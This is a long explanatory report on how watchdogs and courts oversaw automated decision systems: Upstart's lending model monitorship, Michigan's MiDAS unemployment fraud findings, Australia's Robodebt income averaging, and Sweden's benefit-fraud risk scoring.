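The larger disagreement was about how much accuracy a fairer model may lose. Upstart tests its models by dividing past loans into equal groups, called folds. It trains a model on all the folds but one, measures the error on the one left out, and repeats this for each fold. The average error is the model's score.

In this invented example, the baseline is the lender's current model and the alternative has a smaller racial disparity:

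| Fold | Baseline error | Alternative error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,010 | 1,016 | +6 |
| 2 | 970 | 973 | +3 |
| 3 | 1,030 | 1,035 | +5 |
| 4 | 990 | 997 | +7 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 1,004 | +4 |
| Average | 1,000 | 1,005 | +5 |
| Standard error of the average | 10 | | 0.7 |

The standard error estimates how far an average would typically move if the lender repeated the test on new loans. The monitor's uncertainty interval extends one standard error on either side of the baseline's average, from 990 to 1,010. The baseline's average would fall in a range this wide about 68% of the time. The alternative's 1,005 is inside the interval, so the monitor would presume that the alternative serves the business about as well as the baseline.

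Upstart's test compares the two models fold by fold. The alternative is worse on every fold, and the average difference of 5 is about seven times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Under this test, the lender can reject the alternative as measurably worse.

Both calculations are correct. Some folds contain loans that are hard for any model to predict, so the two models' errors rise and fall together. Upstart's test subtracts one from the other, which removes most of that variation and makes the test much better at detecting a small loss of accuracy. The monitor wanted to know whether the loss was small compared with the uncertainty Upstart already accepted whenever it launched a model.

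In the real analysis, the interval was 10 points either side of the baseline, so Model 2, at 4.8 points worse, was well inside it. Upstart's own comparisons used at least 15 results instead of five. The monitor calculated that with that many results, the interval would have been about 5 points either side, and Model 2 would only just have been inside it. A weakness of the monitor's test is that the interval shrinks as a lender tests on more folds, even though a loss of 4.8 points costs investors the same regardless.

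The monitor had other evidence that small differences in the score might not matter in practice. It trained a simplified version of Upstart's model and a less discriminatory alternative on loans made before December 2018. The alternative was 8.9 points worse than the simplified model on other loans from the same period, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from the first quarter of 2019, where it did better on two of five subsets. The test was imperfect because the monitor had used later data to choose which inputs to remove.

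The monitor also objected that if Upstart's standard rejects any alternative that performs measurably worse, a lender can search for alternatives at every update and almost never adopt one. Upstart trains its current model to minimize the error score, so most alternatives will do at least slightly worse. The monitor warned that testing for alternatives could then become "window-dressing". It noted that some other lenders accept larger losses, for example by allowing an alternative the same 5% drop in accuracy that they would tolerate in a model already in use.

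Upstart answered that its position differed from that of those lenders because it depends on money from banks and investors, who choose it for its accuracy and may leave if loans perform worse than it predicted. Its own practice gives this argument some support, since it typically considers a one-point improvement enough to justify updating the model. Nat Hoopes, Upstart's head of public policy, added in American Banker's *In AI-based lending, is there an accuracy vs. fairness tradeoff?* that bank regulators had not indicated that they were comfortable with less accurate default predictions. Stephen Hayes, who led the monitor's legal team, replied that nobody should expect a difference of half a percentage point in a test score to decide whether a lender makes a profit.

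The law did not settle how much accuracy a lender had to give up to use a less discriminatory model. The official commentary on Regulation B said that a practice could be illegal if less discriminatory means could "reasonably" achieve the business need "as well". Some courts had required an alternative to be "equally effective", while others had asked only whether it would serve the need. The monitor knew of no ruling on a comparable case, so its interval was partly a prediction of what a judge would accept. In its final report (Relman Colfax, 2024), the monitor conceded that a court might side with Upstart and require an alternative to match the current model's measured accuracy. It thought a court might instead require a lender to accept a larger loss of accuracy than the monitor had proposed.

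### What Upstart adopted and declined

Upstart accepted nearly all the other recommendations. It improved the disparity tests it runs before each model update, and it searches for alternatives whenever a group's approval ratio is significantly below 0.90. It adopted the monitor's proxy test and the remaining constraints on alternatives. But it would not use the uncertainty interval, and the parties could not agree on a substitute.

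Upstart also limited its use of a newer search method called adversarial debiasing. A second model detects disparities in the first model's results and feeds them back, so that training can reduce them while preserving accuracy. Upstart said that, because of the operating costs, it would use this method to reduce disparities only when the ratio fell below 0.80. Between 0.80 and 0.90 it would generally keep using a more traditional search. The monitor recommended the newer method for any ratio below 0.90 if it worked as well as Upstart believed, but did not check whether it did.

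Upstart also proposed helping underserved borrowers through a special credit programme, which would use neighbourhood to identify disadvantaged applicants and offer them lower rates. The monitor and the two groups declined to collaborate on the programme or endorse it. The monitorship ended in March 2024 with the dispute over accuracy unresolved.

### Later evidence

Upstart has continued to change its model. In its reply to *Educational Redlining*, Upstart said the model contained more than 1,500 variables, and by September 2025 the company was advertising more than 2,500. Upstart says on its website's *Fair lending* page that it still tests for proxies, searches for less discriminatory alternatives and shares the results with its lending partners.

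The figures Upstart promotes to the public instead compare its model with a traditional one. According to its *2025 Access to Credit Report*, Upstart's model approves 41% more applicants than a hypothetical traditional model with seven inputs, and 52% more Black applicants. For 2023, Upstart had put these figures at 101% and 116%. More approvals are a benefit if the borrowers can repay, but these percentages do not give the ratio of approval rates between groups. If the traditional model hypothetically approved Black applicants at 0.70 times the overall rate, a 52% increase for Black applicants and a 41% increase overall would raise that ratio only to about 0.75. The monitor's first report had warned against treating traditional models as the benchmark for fairness, because they also produce disparities.

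## Michigan's unemployment fraud system: reviewing decisions already made

Upstart's monitor studied a lending model and ways to improve it, but Michigan also had to deal with decisions already made. By the time its Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped letting software decide who had committed fraud, it had made tens of thousands of fraud findings and was taking money from many of the people accused. The agency later reviewed more than 60,000 past cases and reversed most of them.

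Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to decide fraud cases in October 2013. The agency had owed the federal government $3.8 billion after the 2008 recession, and the state auditor had found that it might be overlooking millions of dollars in overpayments, according to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*.

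### From mismatched records to seized wages

MiDAS was simple software. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It applied fixed rules, or "logic trees", which the agency had written:

1. MiDAS compared what claimants had reported with what their employers had reported, and flagged any mismatch.
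2. It sent the claimant a questionnaire. People who had chosen online correspondence had 10 days to answer, and people who used paper had 14.
3. If no answer arrived in time, the rules required a finding that the claimant had deliberately misled the agency. Some multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if the claimant also said that any mistake was unintentional.
4. MiDAS sent notices demanding the overpaid benefits plus a penalty of two to four times that amount. They explained why the agency thought it had overpaid, but not why it thought the claimant had lied.
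5. If the claimant neither appealed within 30 days nor paid, the state took her tax refunds and then part of her wages.

Fraud requires intent, and MiDAS had no way to assess intent.

The agency also used MiDAS on old claims, some from as far back as 2007, according to Government Technology. People who had stopped claiming had little reason to check their online accounts. Patti Jo Cahoo last drew benefits in June 2013. In May 2014, the agency posted a questionnaire to her account and emailed her to check it. She did not answer, and a year later the agency demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a penalty of $28,380. Cahoo admitted deleting some of the agency's emails, which was careless but not evidence of fraud.

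In 2014 the agency recorded more than 26,000 fraud cases, over five times its yearly average, as Michigan Public (2015) reported.

### How oversight arrived

Claimants could appeal from the start, and those who did usually won. Judges upheld the agency in only 8% of fraud appeals, according to Open Minds' account of a state audit, *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). But each appeal could correct only one person's case, and the backlog of appeals of all kinds peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). Appeals eventually resolved 4,955 of the fraud cases from the MiDAS period, or about 7%, and nobody appealed the other 62,784.

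The Sugar Law Center, a legal advocacy group in Detroit, challenged the whole system in a federal lawsuit, which Michigan Public's *Lawsuit* (2015) reported that April. In August 2015 the agency stopped making fraud findings automatically and said trained staff would make them instead. The judge let the case continue, noting in *Zynda et al v. Zimmer et al* that the claimants also objected to the questionnaires and notices, which the agency could keep using without MiDAS.

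State auditors published critical reports in February and April 2016. The April audit found that the agency needed to tell people more clearly why it was accusing them, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). Sander Levin, a Michigan congressman, was also pressing the state to reopen old cases. The governor's office replied that state law barred it from reviewing cases more than a year old. Michigan Public (2016) reported in May that, according to Levin, the US Department of Labor had told his side this was untrue for cases where the state had not followed federal rules. A one-year limit would have prevented the state from reviewing findings from the first 19 of the 22 months in which MiDAS had decided cases.

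The agency first reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that the computer had made alone and concluded that 20,965 of them, or 93%, were not fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims*. In January 2017 it extended the review to cases that staff had also worked on. Soon afterwards it settled the federal lawsuit, agreeing to suspend collection under the automated system and to complete the review. Michigan also passed a law against basing a fraud finding solely on a discrepancy that a computer had identified.

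### How many findings the agency reversed

The full results are in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The review covered 62,784 cases involving 49,910 people, and the agency said it was refunding more than $20.8 million. News reports variously gave the reversal rate as 85% or 70%. The first figure applies only to findings that the computer made alone, and the second to all the cases:

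| How the agency made the finding | Cases | Reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,166 |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,939 |
| All cases | 62,784 | 70% | 44,105 |

The exact number of reversals was 43,928, according to MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017). The table's total is slightly higher because the agency rounded its percentages. Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017) applied the 85% to every case, overstating the number of reversals by about 9,400.

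The 93% reversal rate from the first review is also compatible with the final 85%. If the 40,195 computer-only cases include all 22,427 from the first review, the agency must have reversed about 74% of the rest. This is uncertain because the agency's count of affected cases kept changing. In the spring of 2017, it still described the whole review as covering roughly 50,000 cases.

According to the agency, in most of the reversed cases people had still received benefits they were not entitled to, but had not intended to commit fraud. They could still owe the overpayment but not the penalty, which at the highest rate made up four fifths of the total owed.

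By the agency's own assessment, about 30% of these fraud findings were correct, a measure auditors call precision. The review could not show how much fraud MiDAS had missed, because it covered only people the system had flagged.

### What the investigators added

An investigator had worked on 22,589 of the cases, and the agency still reversed 44% of those findings. This is about half the reversal rate for findings made by the computer alone, but the investigators may not explain the difference, because the cases sent to them may already have differed from the rest.

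Human involvement in a case could also be minimal. An employee opened three fraud cases against Kristen Mendyk, another plaintiff in the Cahoo lawsuit. The system's log shows that MiDAS then moved each from "pending adjudication" to "issue closed" within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. The agency's witness nevertheless testified that an examiner had made the findings.

Employees handled much more of Michelle Davison's case, and their names appear beside all but one of the steps in the log. The agency had sent her questionnaire to an address where, she said, she no longer lived. She gave the agency her new address in December 2014, but it did not resend the questionnaire and issued another fraud finding in January. She won her appeal in 2017. Staff used the same logic trees as the computer, so an unanswered questionnaire led to a fraud finding whether a person or the computer handled the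 case.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives interim figures on the reasons for 6,872 reversals in cases with staff involvement. In 72%, the agency had averaged a claimant's wages over a whole quarter, a practice that the Department of Labor disallowed and that Australia's Robodebt scheme also used. An investigator could follow that policy correctly and still get the case wrong. In another 15%, the agency reached the claimant and learned something new, and in 7.5% it considered information that arrived after the original decision. A more persistent investigator might have caught some of the errors in these last two groups.

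Reviewers also need to be free to disagree with the computer. CSG, a consulting company that advised the agency on MiDAS, had recommended that examiners review the system's proposed decisions, but examiners who disagreed would have needed a manager's approval. CSG also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination". The agency's system left even less room for review, because MiDAS could issue findings without an examiner.

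Critics of the agency dispute how much changed when staff took over in August 2015. Nine months later, John Philo of the Sugar Law Center said the state was still deciding fraud cases automatically. A lawyer later told Metro Times that staff were now applying many of the same abusive standards. The available figures do not settle the matter. In the year to September 2016, judges reversed or modified 41% of the agency's decisions on appeal, but this covers every kind of case, and claimants often brought new facts to their hearings.

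The look-back was also a human review by the same agency, and it overturned most of the findings. This time, reviewers had to ask whether the claimant had been overpaid and, if so, whether the claimant had meant to deceive. They also generally rejected averaged wages unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown. The change in rules probably mattered more than having a person review the cases, although no test separated the two effects.

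### Refunds and damages

Most reversals did not lead to a refund, often because the agency had never collected any of the penalty. In the interim figures, it owed refunds in only 13% of reversed cases. Where it had collected money, the refund did not cover the consequences of losing it. Democrats in the state legislature objected that the $20.8 million in refunds left out late fees and court charges, and said that some families had lost their homes or gone bankrupt. WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* reported that the state also dropped criminal charges against 186 people.

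The look-back also depended on the contact details the agency had on file, which had caused some of the original errors. When the agency reconsidered Mendyk's case in October 2016, its letter came back as undeliverable. By then the state had taken $5,983.71 from her wages and tax refunds.

Compensation for the wider harm required a separate lawsuit. Grant Bauserman had protested a $19,910 demand on time, but the agency took his tax refund anyway in June 2015. He sued that September. Three weeks later the agency accepted that he had been entitled to his benefits, and it later returned his money. His case continued as a proposed class action for damages, whose history the Michigan Supreme Court recounts in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022).

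The first dispute was over the six-month deadline for such claims. In 2019 the court ruled that the six months began when the state first took someone's property, not when it issued the fraud finding. This meant Bauserman had sued in time, but it excluded anyone whose money the state had first taken before 9 March 2015, six months before he sued. The people MiDAS had harmed earliest were therefore the most likely to be excluded. Mendyk, for instance, would have been too late, because the state began collecting from her in May 2014.

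In July 2022 the court ruled four to three that claimants could seek damages for a violation of the state constitution's guarantee of due process, because no other adequate remedy existed. The dissenting justices did not think the court should create such a remedy here, and two of them argued that only the legislature could ever do so. The court assumed for this ruling that the claimants' allegations were true, so it did not decide whether the agency had broken the law.

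The state agreed to pay $20 million that October. Bridge Michigan reported that a judge gave final approval in January 2024, more than ten years after MiDAS began deciding cases. About 3,200 people had qualified and joined the settlement, equivalent to about 6% of the 49,910 people in the look-back review, and they were due to receive cheques within months. The average share would be $6,250 before lawyers' fees, and a lawyer for the claimants said that everyone in the class would receive more than they had lost.

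Cahoo, Mendyk, Davison and two others also sued CSG and FAST Enterprises, the company that built MiDAS. FAST argued that the agency had written the rules and was solely responsible. The federal court accepted that the agency had the final say, but let the claim proceed because FAST had configured almost all of the system and had contracted to develop its notices. The ruling decided only whether the claimants could bring the case, not whether the companies were liable.

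### After MiDAS

In 2015 the agency had switched off only the automatic fraud findings and kept MiDAS for its other work. According to Michigan Capitol Confidential, a later state audit found that the agency had programmed its fraud software incorrectly and had set penalties too low at least 49.4% of the time. The auditors estimated that the agency might have missed $840 million in penalties.

In 2023 the agency hired Deloitte to build a replacement, at a reported cost of $78 million, and expected it to be fully working by 2025. The new system, MiUI, launched in full on 9 November 2026, according to *UIA launches new unemployment system, MiUI* (Daily Press, 2026). *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system* (Briscoe, 2026) reported that state officials want it to automate routine work so that staff can spend more time on complicated claims. Claimants can no longer file a new claim by phone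 or use the old automated phone line to confirm that they still qualify. They will therefore rely more on online accounts, where Cahoo and others missed their questionnaires. This makes it more important that the agency has committed to sending fraud findings by post as well as by email (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases*, 2017).

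## Australia's Robodebt: a watchdog review that did not stop the scheme

Michigan's unemployment agency had averaged some claimants' wages over a quarter. Australia's Department of Human Services, which paid welfare benefits through its agency Centrelink, averaged recipients' wages over a whole year and used the result to demand money back. The scheme, nicknamed Robodebt, began in July 2015. In early 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, reviewed it and recommended improvements. The department kept averaging until November 2019, when the government conceded in court that it had acted unlawfully.

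### How averaging creates a debt

In Australia, a person's benefit for a fortnight depends on what they earned in that fortnight, but the scheme used tax office data on annual pay. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people involved in the scheme, the department divided a person's annual pay by 26 and compared the result with the earnings they had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the department inferred that the person had under-reported their earnings.

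Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the tax year, or $26,000 in total. She then loses her job and claims a benefit of $500 a fortnight for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting that she earns nothing. Suppose also that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $150 a fortnight.

| Per fortnight | While working | While on benefits |
|---|---|---|
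| Actual earnings | $2,000 | $0 |
| Averaged earnings | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she received | none | $500 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | no claim | $75 |
| Apparent overpayment | none | $425 |

Over 13 fortnights the apparent overpayment is $5,525, or $6,077.50 with the 10% penalty the department could add, but she owes nothing. If she had earned $1,000 every fortnight and hidden it, she would have owed the $5,525. Her annual pay is $26,000 either way, so the department cannot tell from the tax data which happened.

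The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* explains that irregular earnings are common among people on benefits, especially students, whose academic year straddles two tax years. The department had evidence of the problem before the scheme started. In its own 2014 analysis, just over 95% of the debts it calculated by averaging differed from the amounts it calculated by hand. The Royal Commission, a public inquiry, reported this finding in July 2023, according to an official summary released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

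### Who had to prove what

Before Robodebt, staff seldom used averaging. When they did, the recipient had usually agreed to it and other information suggested that their income was steady. The department also had legal powers to obtain fortnightly pay records itself.

Under Robodebt, the department asked recipients to show that the average was wrong and demanded repayment if they did not. The Ombudsman found that this had shifted "complex fact finding and data entry functions" from the department to the individual, according to The Guardian's *Centrelink debt scandal* (2017). Some reviews went back to the 2010–11 tax year, so people could need payslips several years old. In a 2015 pilot, about 60% of recipients did not respond when the department tried to contact them, far more than it had assumed. As in Michigan, people who did not respond could be left with debts they did not owe.

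### Legal warnings

The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare law, had warned against the idea from the start. In November 2014 its lawyers advised that debts calculated by averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. Human Services responded by removing references to averaging from its proposal. In March 2015 a Cabinet committee approved a version stating that the way overpayments were calculated would not change. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that Mark Withnell, a senior Human Services manager, had intentionally misled Social Services officials while the two departments were preparing the proposal.

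Recipients could also appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that averaged tax data could not prove a debt. He told Human Services to recalculate the debt from fortnightly pay records. The department's lawyers found no grounds for an appeal. But the tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so Human Services could accept the ruling for one person and go on averaging everyone else's income. The department did not tell other tribunal members about such rulings. It considered itself free to reject their reasoning because not every member agreed with that reasoning.

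One explanation for not appealing was concern for the claimants' wellbeing, but the Royal Commission was sceptical. Social Services dropped an appeal against another ruling, from May 2018, after someone pointed out in an internal note that the appeal would make the question of legality public. In August 2018, the law firm Clayton Utz sent Social Services unfavourable draft advice on averaging. The department paid for the advice but never had it finalised.

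### What the Ombudsman examined

The Ombudsman's office received 331 complaints about the scheme between November 2016 and March 2017, according to an answer published by the Parliament of Australia. In January 2017, Richard Glenn, the acting Ombudsman, opened an investigation that covered, among other things, whether the scheme complied with legislation.

The published findings were mostly about administration. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman publishes report on Centrelink's automated debt system* (2017) lists problems with usability, transparency, communication and planning, and Human Services agreed to all eight recommendations. But the report also concluded that the system "is capable of accurately calculating the debt" (Computerworld, *Ombudsman*, 2017). That was true only if recipients supplied the missing fortnightly figures or had steady earnings. A better website might have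 helped the woman in the example upload her payslips, but if she had lost them, she would still have faced a demand for $5,525.

### What officials withheld

The Royal Commission found that both departments had acted to deceive the Ombudsman. It reconstructed the exchanges over the 2014 legal advice:

1. On 16 January 2017, Social Services officials met the Ombudsman's staff and did not mention the advice.
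2. Social Services then obtained new advice, which defended averaging as a last resort. The Royal Commission found that this advice was wrong and that a colleague had put pressure on the lawyer who wrote it.
3. On 19 February the Ombudsman's office asked about the legal basis for averaging. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, decided to withhold the 2014 advice.
4. Human Services separately gave the Ombudsman a 2015 ministerial briefing that mentioned a need to change the law, and his office asked Social Services about it.
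5. On 1 March Social Services sent both pieces of advice, with the false explanation that Human Services had since adjusted the process to meet its concerns.

Human Services also failed to hand over draft advice from its own lawyers. The head of Social Services then wrote to the Ombudsman that his department was satisfied the scheme was lawful. He had not checked, and did not know about the 2014 advice. The Ombudsman gave the letter substantial weight and printed it as an appendix to the report.

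Glenn's office had the 2014 advice for almost six weeks before it published its report, so deception does not fully explain the outcome. Glenn told the Royal Commission that he had still doubted the departments' legal position and should have referred the matter to a tribunal, according to InDaily's *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry* (2023). His draft report had raised questions about legality, but the final version left them out. The Royal Commission thought he should have kept them in, even though they were unresolved.

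His office had also requested documents without using its power to compel them. It had assumed that public servants would cooperate in good faith, according to the Senate Legal and Constitutional Affairs Legislation Committee's *Introduction and key issues*. Officials at Human Services also had a good deal of influence over the text. One of them, Jason McNamara, readily admitted trying to influence the Ombudsman, and InDaily's *Robodebt officials ‘co-wrote’ Ombudsman’s report* (2022) said senior officials had in effect co-written the report.

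Human Services defended averaging as a long-standing practice that it used only when recipients had not supplied better information. Its chief lawyer later told a new departmental head that decision-makers could rely on the best evidence available. The Royal Commission replied that the best available evidence must still be good enough to support the decision.

### A shield for the scheme

Alan Tudge, the minister for Human Services, used the Ombudsman's report to deflect criticism. When Michael Keenan succeeded him in December 2017, officials told Keenan that the scheme's legal basis was sound and that the Ombudsman had endorsed its ability to determine debts accurately. Keenan said that he had relied on the report. The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious to senior ACT* quotes the Royal Commission's conclusion that the investigation "did more harm than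 good" and had lent the scheme a "veneer of legitimacy". The misunderstanding persisted in 2026, when the National Anti-Corruption Commission wrote that the Ombudsman had determined in 2017 that the system complied with legislation, although the Royal Commission had criticised the report for not commenting on whether it did.

The scheme changed in 2017, partly because of the review and partly because Tudge wanted to repair its reputation. About 80% of the letters sent in the second half of 2016 led to a debt, compared with about 52% under the redesigned scheme. The drop may mean that more people managed to show they owed nothing, but the department may also have been writing to different people. The department added a manual step before staff could average someone's income. But it left the averaging rule unchanged, and in each of the next three financial years it used averaging in 52% to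 66% of the debts it calculated.

A Senate committee and the national audit office also examined the scheme around this time, but it continued. Parliamentary privilege limited how the Royal Commission could use their evidence. By July 2017 Tudge knew that at least two people had died by suicide and that their families considered the scheme a factor, but he did not order a comprehensive review.

The Ombudsman's office had another chance to challenge the scheme in 2019, when a new Ombudsman, Michael Manthorpe, checked whether Human Services had carried out the 2017 recommendations. His draft had a section on the scheme's legality. Renée Leon, who then headed the department, told him that the legal position was "not uncertain" and asked him to remove the section because it might influence a court case, which he did. Two weeks later, the government's own lawyers advised that the claimant in that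 case had good prospects. Leon did not correct what she had told Manthorpe, and in April the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) announced that the department had made "significant progress" on the recommendations.

### How the courts ended it

The claimant, Madeleine Masterton, had sued in February 2019. Human Services recalculated her debt within days, and the Royal Commission found that the government had tried to avoid a ruling on averaging. In June a second claimant, Deanna Amato, sued. Centrelink said she owed $2,754 for study support she had received in 2012, but it had sent its letters to her old address. She learned of the debt when the government took her entire tax refund of $1,709.87, according to Carney (2019).

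In September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded that averaging did not comply with welfare law. The minister did not see this opinion for five weeks. On 19 November the government announced that it would stop raising debts on averaged income alone. Eight days later it agreed to court orders in Amato's case. It conceded that the debt, the 10% penalty and the seizure of her refund were unlawful, as The Canberra Times' *Government loses robodebt case in Federal Court* reported.

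Amato's case succeeded where the tribunal rulings had not, partly because it was public, so the government could no longer accept the legal argument for one person while rejecting it for everyone else.

### Repayment and compensation

Between 2016 and 2019 the government collected more than $750 million from almost 400,000 people, according to Canberra Daily's *Secret robodebt scandal report made public*. The government later promised to refund the money it had wrongly collected through averaging and to cancel the remaining debts based on averaging.

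A class action on behalf of about 648,000 people settled in 2020 for a further $112 million, including legal costs, an average of about $173 across the whole class. The settlement paid some of those people interest on money the government had held, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. The Royal Commission then revealed much more about what officials had known, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another $475 million, subject to court approval.

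The scheme also lost money. The government had budgeted for savings of $4.77 billion. The Royal Commission put the actual savings at about $406 million and the cost of running and winding up the scheme at $971 million, a net loss of $565 million.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission found in 2026 that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, Wilson by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman. It cleared the other four people it investigated. It did not refer Withnell's or Wilson's case to prosecutors, because key admissions were inadmissible in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was too weak.

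### What has become law

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made two recommendations specifically about automated decisions. The first was that the government consider a consistent legal framework, under which agencies would explain their automated decisions in plain language, offer a clear route to review and let independent experts examine their rules and algorithms. The second was that it consider giving a public body the power to monitor and audit automated decision systems.

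Neither had become law by late 2026. In 2023 the government promised only to consider both ideas, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. It consulted the public on the framework, and in July 2026 it made the Attorney-General responsible for developing one. Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced her own bill that September. OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026) lists the bill as still before parliament and says it would require agencies to assess risks and explain decisions, and would generally stop them from automating discretionary judgements.

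In early 2025, Parliament strengthened the Ombudsman's powers through the *Oversight Legislation Amendment (Robodebt Royal Commission Response and Other Measures) Act 2025* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025). The Act requires officials to assist the Ombudsman and lets investigators search an agency's records directly, including remotely. Civil Liberties Australia, an advocacy group, objected that the law does not guarantee a tough Ombudsman. Matthew Groves, a law professor, called it a small and sensible step alongside other reforms, such as replacing the appeals tribunal. The new powers would have made it harder to hide the 2014 advice, but they would not have made Glenn publish the doubts he already had.

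Agencies continue to automate decisions. In January 2026 the information commissioner reported that only four of 23 agencies authorised to use automated decisions disclosed this use on their websites, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. Since November 2025 an automated tool has set funding levels for elderly people's care, and human assessors have been unable to override it. The Senate has voted to allow overrides, but the lower house had not passed the bill by July. A bill on disability support would let computers make decisions that call for judgement, with too few safeguards according to Santow and Sacher (2026).

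In October 2026 the employment department said it would resume some of the most severe automated penalties for welfare recipients. It had begun suspending them more than two years earlier because of IT errors and failures to apply welfare policy correctly. The department said it was making the necessary IT changes and improving staff training. *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) reported advocates' objection that the government had not shown how it had fixed the unlawful decisions.

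## Sweden's benefit fraud model: an audit refused, then a model withdrawn

In 2018 Sweden's Social Insurance Inspectorate (ISF) concluded that a model for picking out suspect benefit claims did not treat people equally. The ISF was more direct than Australia's Ombudsman, who had left his doubts about the law out of his report on Robodebt. The agency that ran the Swedish model rejected the ISF's finding and kept using machine learning to select claims until the summer of 2025.

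### Who gets checked

The Swedish Social Insurance Agency, Försäkringskassan, pays temporary parental benefit to parents who miss work to look after a sick child. The benefit costs just over six billion kronor a year, according to Försäkringskassan's *Felaktiga utbetalningar av tillfällig föräldrapenning* (2018). Parents declare on their honour that the child is ill. The agency's *Felaktiga utbetalningar från tillfällig föräldrapenning* (2019) explains that some wrong claims are dishonest and others are mistakes, and that the agency cannot afford to check every claim.

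The agency had used machine learning to give applicants a risk score since at least 2013, according to Amnesty International's *Sweden* (2024). Applicants with the highest scores went automatically to a separate control department, whose investigators suspect criminal intent from the start, whereas the ordinary case workers who carry out some checks allow for honest mistakes. The investigators can look through a parent's social media accounts, get information from schools and banks, and interview neighbours.

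Försäkringskassan (2025) told the government that most of its risk profiles select people for checks after payment, but that it also checks some claims for this benefit before paying. A flag can therefore delay payment to a parent who has already lost wages. Lighthouse Reports (2024) described parents who could not afford essentials as a result.

### The finding the agency rejected

For its 2018 report, *Profilering som urvalsmetod för riktade kontroller*, ISF obtained the results of the agency's investigations. It compared each group's share of the mistakes the model found with that group's share of the mistakes in a random sample. If women made half of all mistakes but two thirds of those the model found, for example, the model would be more likely to catch a woman's mistake than a man's. ISF concluded that the model, as then designed, failed to treat applicants equally.

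The agency replied that it was unclear whether ISF had used accepted tests. This objection had some basis, since fairness measures can conflict. But the agency did not have to persuade ISF, which can neither impose sanctions nor issue rules, as its director-general, Ighe (2022), noted in *Det här är Inspektionen för socialförsäkringen*.

A government-appointed privacy committee warned about the practice in 2016, calling it "citizen profiling." In 2020 the agency's own data protection officer warned that it had no legal basis under EU data protection law for profiling people.

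### Getting the data from the watchdog

In October 2021 Lighthouse Reports, working with the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet, made a freedom-of-information request about the agency's risk scoring, and the agency refused. Over the next three years the reporters sent dozens more requests and went to court twice. The agency would not tell them how many people the model had flagged, or whether it had trained its models on random samples. As an experiment, they asked for figures the agency had already published in its annual reports, and it said these were confidential.

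The reporters then found the ISF report and asked ISF for the data behind it. ISF gave them the dataset, which the agency had refused to release. The audit had failed to change the model, but through it a second public body had obtained a copy of the data and was willing to disclose it.

The reporters never got the model, its code or a list of its inputs, so they could measure what it had done in 2017 but not explain why. They had the opposite problem in Rotterdam, where the city gave them a model they could run but no record of who had broken the rules.

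### What the 6,129 cases showed

The dataset covers 6,129 people whose claims the agency investigated in 2017, and records whether investigators found a mistake. The agency picked 1,047 of them at random, and the model flagged the other 5,082. The random cases show how often each group makes mistakes, and the model's cases show how often its flags were correct.

Calculating the false positive rate for men requires an estimate of how many male applicants made no mistakes. About 977,730 people applied for the benefit that year, and men made up 43.94% of the random sample, so Lighthouse Reports estimated that about 430,000 applicants were men. Multiplying that figure by the share of men in the random sample who made no mistakes gives the required estimate.

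Each figure below is the first group's rate divided by the second group's. People have a foreign background if they or both their parents were born abroad.

| Groups compared | Selection rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women / men | over 1.5 | over 1.7 | 0.93 |
| Foreign / Swedish background | nearly 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
| No degree / degree | 3.3 | over 3 | 1.19 |
| Income below / above the median | 3.0 | over 3 | 1.09 |

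The case against the model is clearest for women. It selected them more often than men and wrongly flagged them more often, and a smaller share of the women it selected had made mistakes. Chouldechova's identity shows that a model's error rates can be forced to differ when one group makes more mistakes than another. But women made no more mistakes than men in the random sample, so the identity does not justify their higher false positive rate.

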